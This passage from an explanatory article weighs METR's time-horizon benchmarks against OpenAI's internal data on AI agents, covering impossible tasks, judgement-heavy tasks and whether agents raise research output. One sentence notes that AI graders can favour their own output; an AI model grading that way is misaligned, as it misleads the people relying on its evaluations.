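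Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41 for matching models. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to release them. Without those figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its agents do better on delegated work.

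The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its set, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed with the available data or permissions. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to make up a very large share of OpenAI's tasks to explain all of it.

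Differences in the estimates of human time could explain as much of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, they should be shorter than METR's, which are for newcomers. In METR's test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. That difference would account for much of an 18-fold gap, though it comes from only a handful of tasks.

Naam also argues that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than in the forecasts. OpenAI's figures partly support this. On the curve used above, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's November results, which suggests somewhat slower progress. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, which suggests that agents became able to do more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Both growth estimates are based on only two success rates per month,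 so small errors in those rates could change them considerably.

The title of Naam's article claims more than this evidence supports. METR's chart shows performance on METR's tasks, and METR had warned that an eight-hour horizon would not mean an AI could do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The data are stronger evidence against forecasts that equate the two than against the chart itself. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the difference between its tasks and real work and has been trying to improve its tests.

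### Tasks that depend on judgement

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents' abilities were uneven. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding existing software, finding security flaws or making programs faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on tasks that involve judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The staff design evaluations for a living, and a design could be clear and workable without being useful to them. The number of designs also matters, because with none useful out of 20, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as about 14%.

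In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result fits easily on a time-horizon chart, because more time doesn't necessarily help someone who can't tell a good idea from a bad one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the change to more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

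How well benchmark results carry over to real work also depends on the passing mark. If experts grade an agent's reports against the standard they expect of employees and give each one 80%, the average is high, but none of the reports meets the standard. Each may be a good draft, but somebody still has to find the errors.

Judgement is also hard to grade automatically, because AI graders can favour their own output. This could bias any figure that depends on an AI grader, including OpenAI's success rates. OpenAI limits the risk by counting only tasks where it could find a definite outcome, but such outcomes are easier to find for code that runs or crashes than for a choice of research direction.

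### Whether organisations get more done

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was spending more than $7,000. The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much scientific output.

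The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, reaching its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says this increase correlates with greater use of Codex, but also that its computing power grew significantly over the same period. More computing power would allow more experiments even without agents, and the extra experiments may be less valuable than the ones researchers would have chosen under a tighter limit.

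Some evidence comes from everyday work at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions moved. Agents seem to have taken over some troubleshooting that colleagues used to do, though the report gives no figure for the hours saved.

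Faster work on one part of a job speeds up the whole only in proportion to that part's share. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If programming takes 40% of a team's time and agents make it five times as fast, the team becomes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming were instant, the team would be only about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning, and Fortune (2026) reported that people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

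The best evidence of how agents affect an organisation's output would compare similar teams with and without them. OpenAI's figures describe its own operation and include no such comparison. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is closer to a measure of output, but METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

One alternative is to count results that outsiders can see. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked discoveries over time and found that reports of security flaws rose sharply in 2026, including in the widely used programs cURL, OpenSSL and Firefox. Such counts are hard to interpret because they include what people achieve with AI as well as what agents do alone, and they can rise because more people are searching. METR also warns that mistakes probably remain, since AI agents collected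 and analysed the data. Finding security flaws is one of the tasks where METR had found agents strongest, because a program can often confirm that a flaw is real. A similar rise in fields where results are harder to check would be better evidence that the gains extend beyond work resembling the benchmarks.
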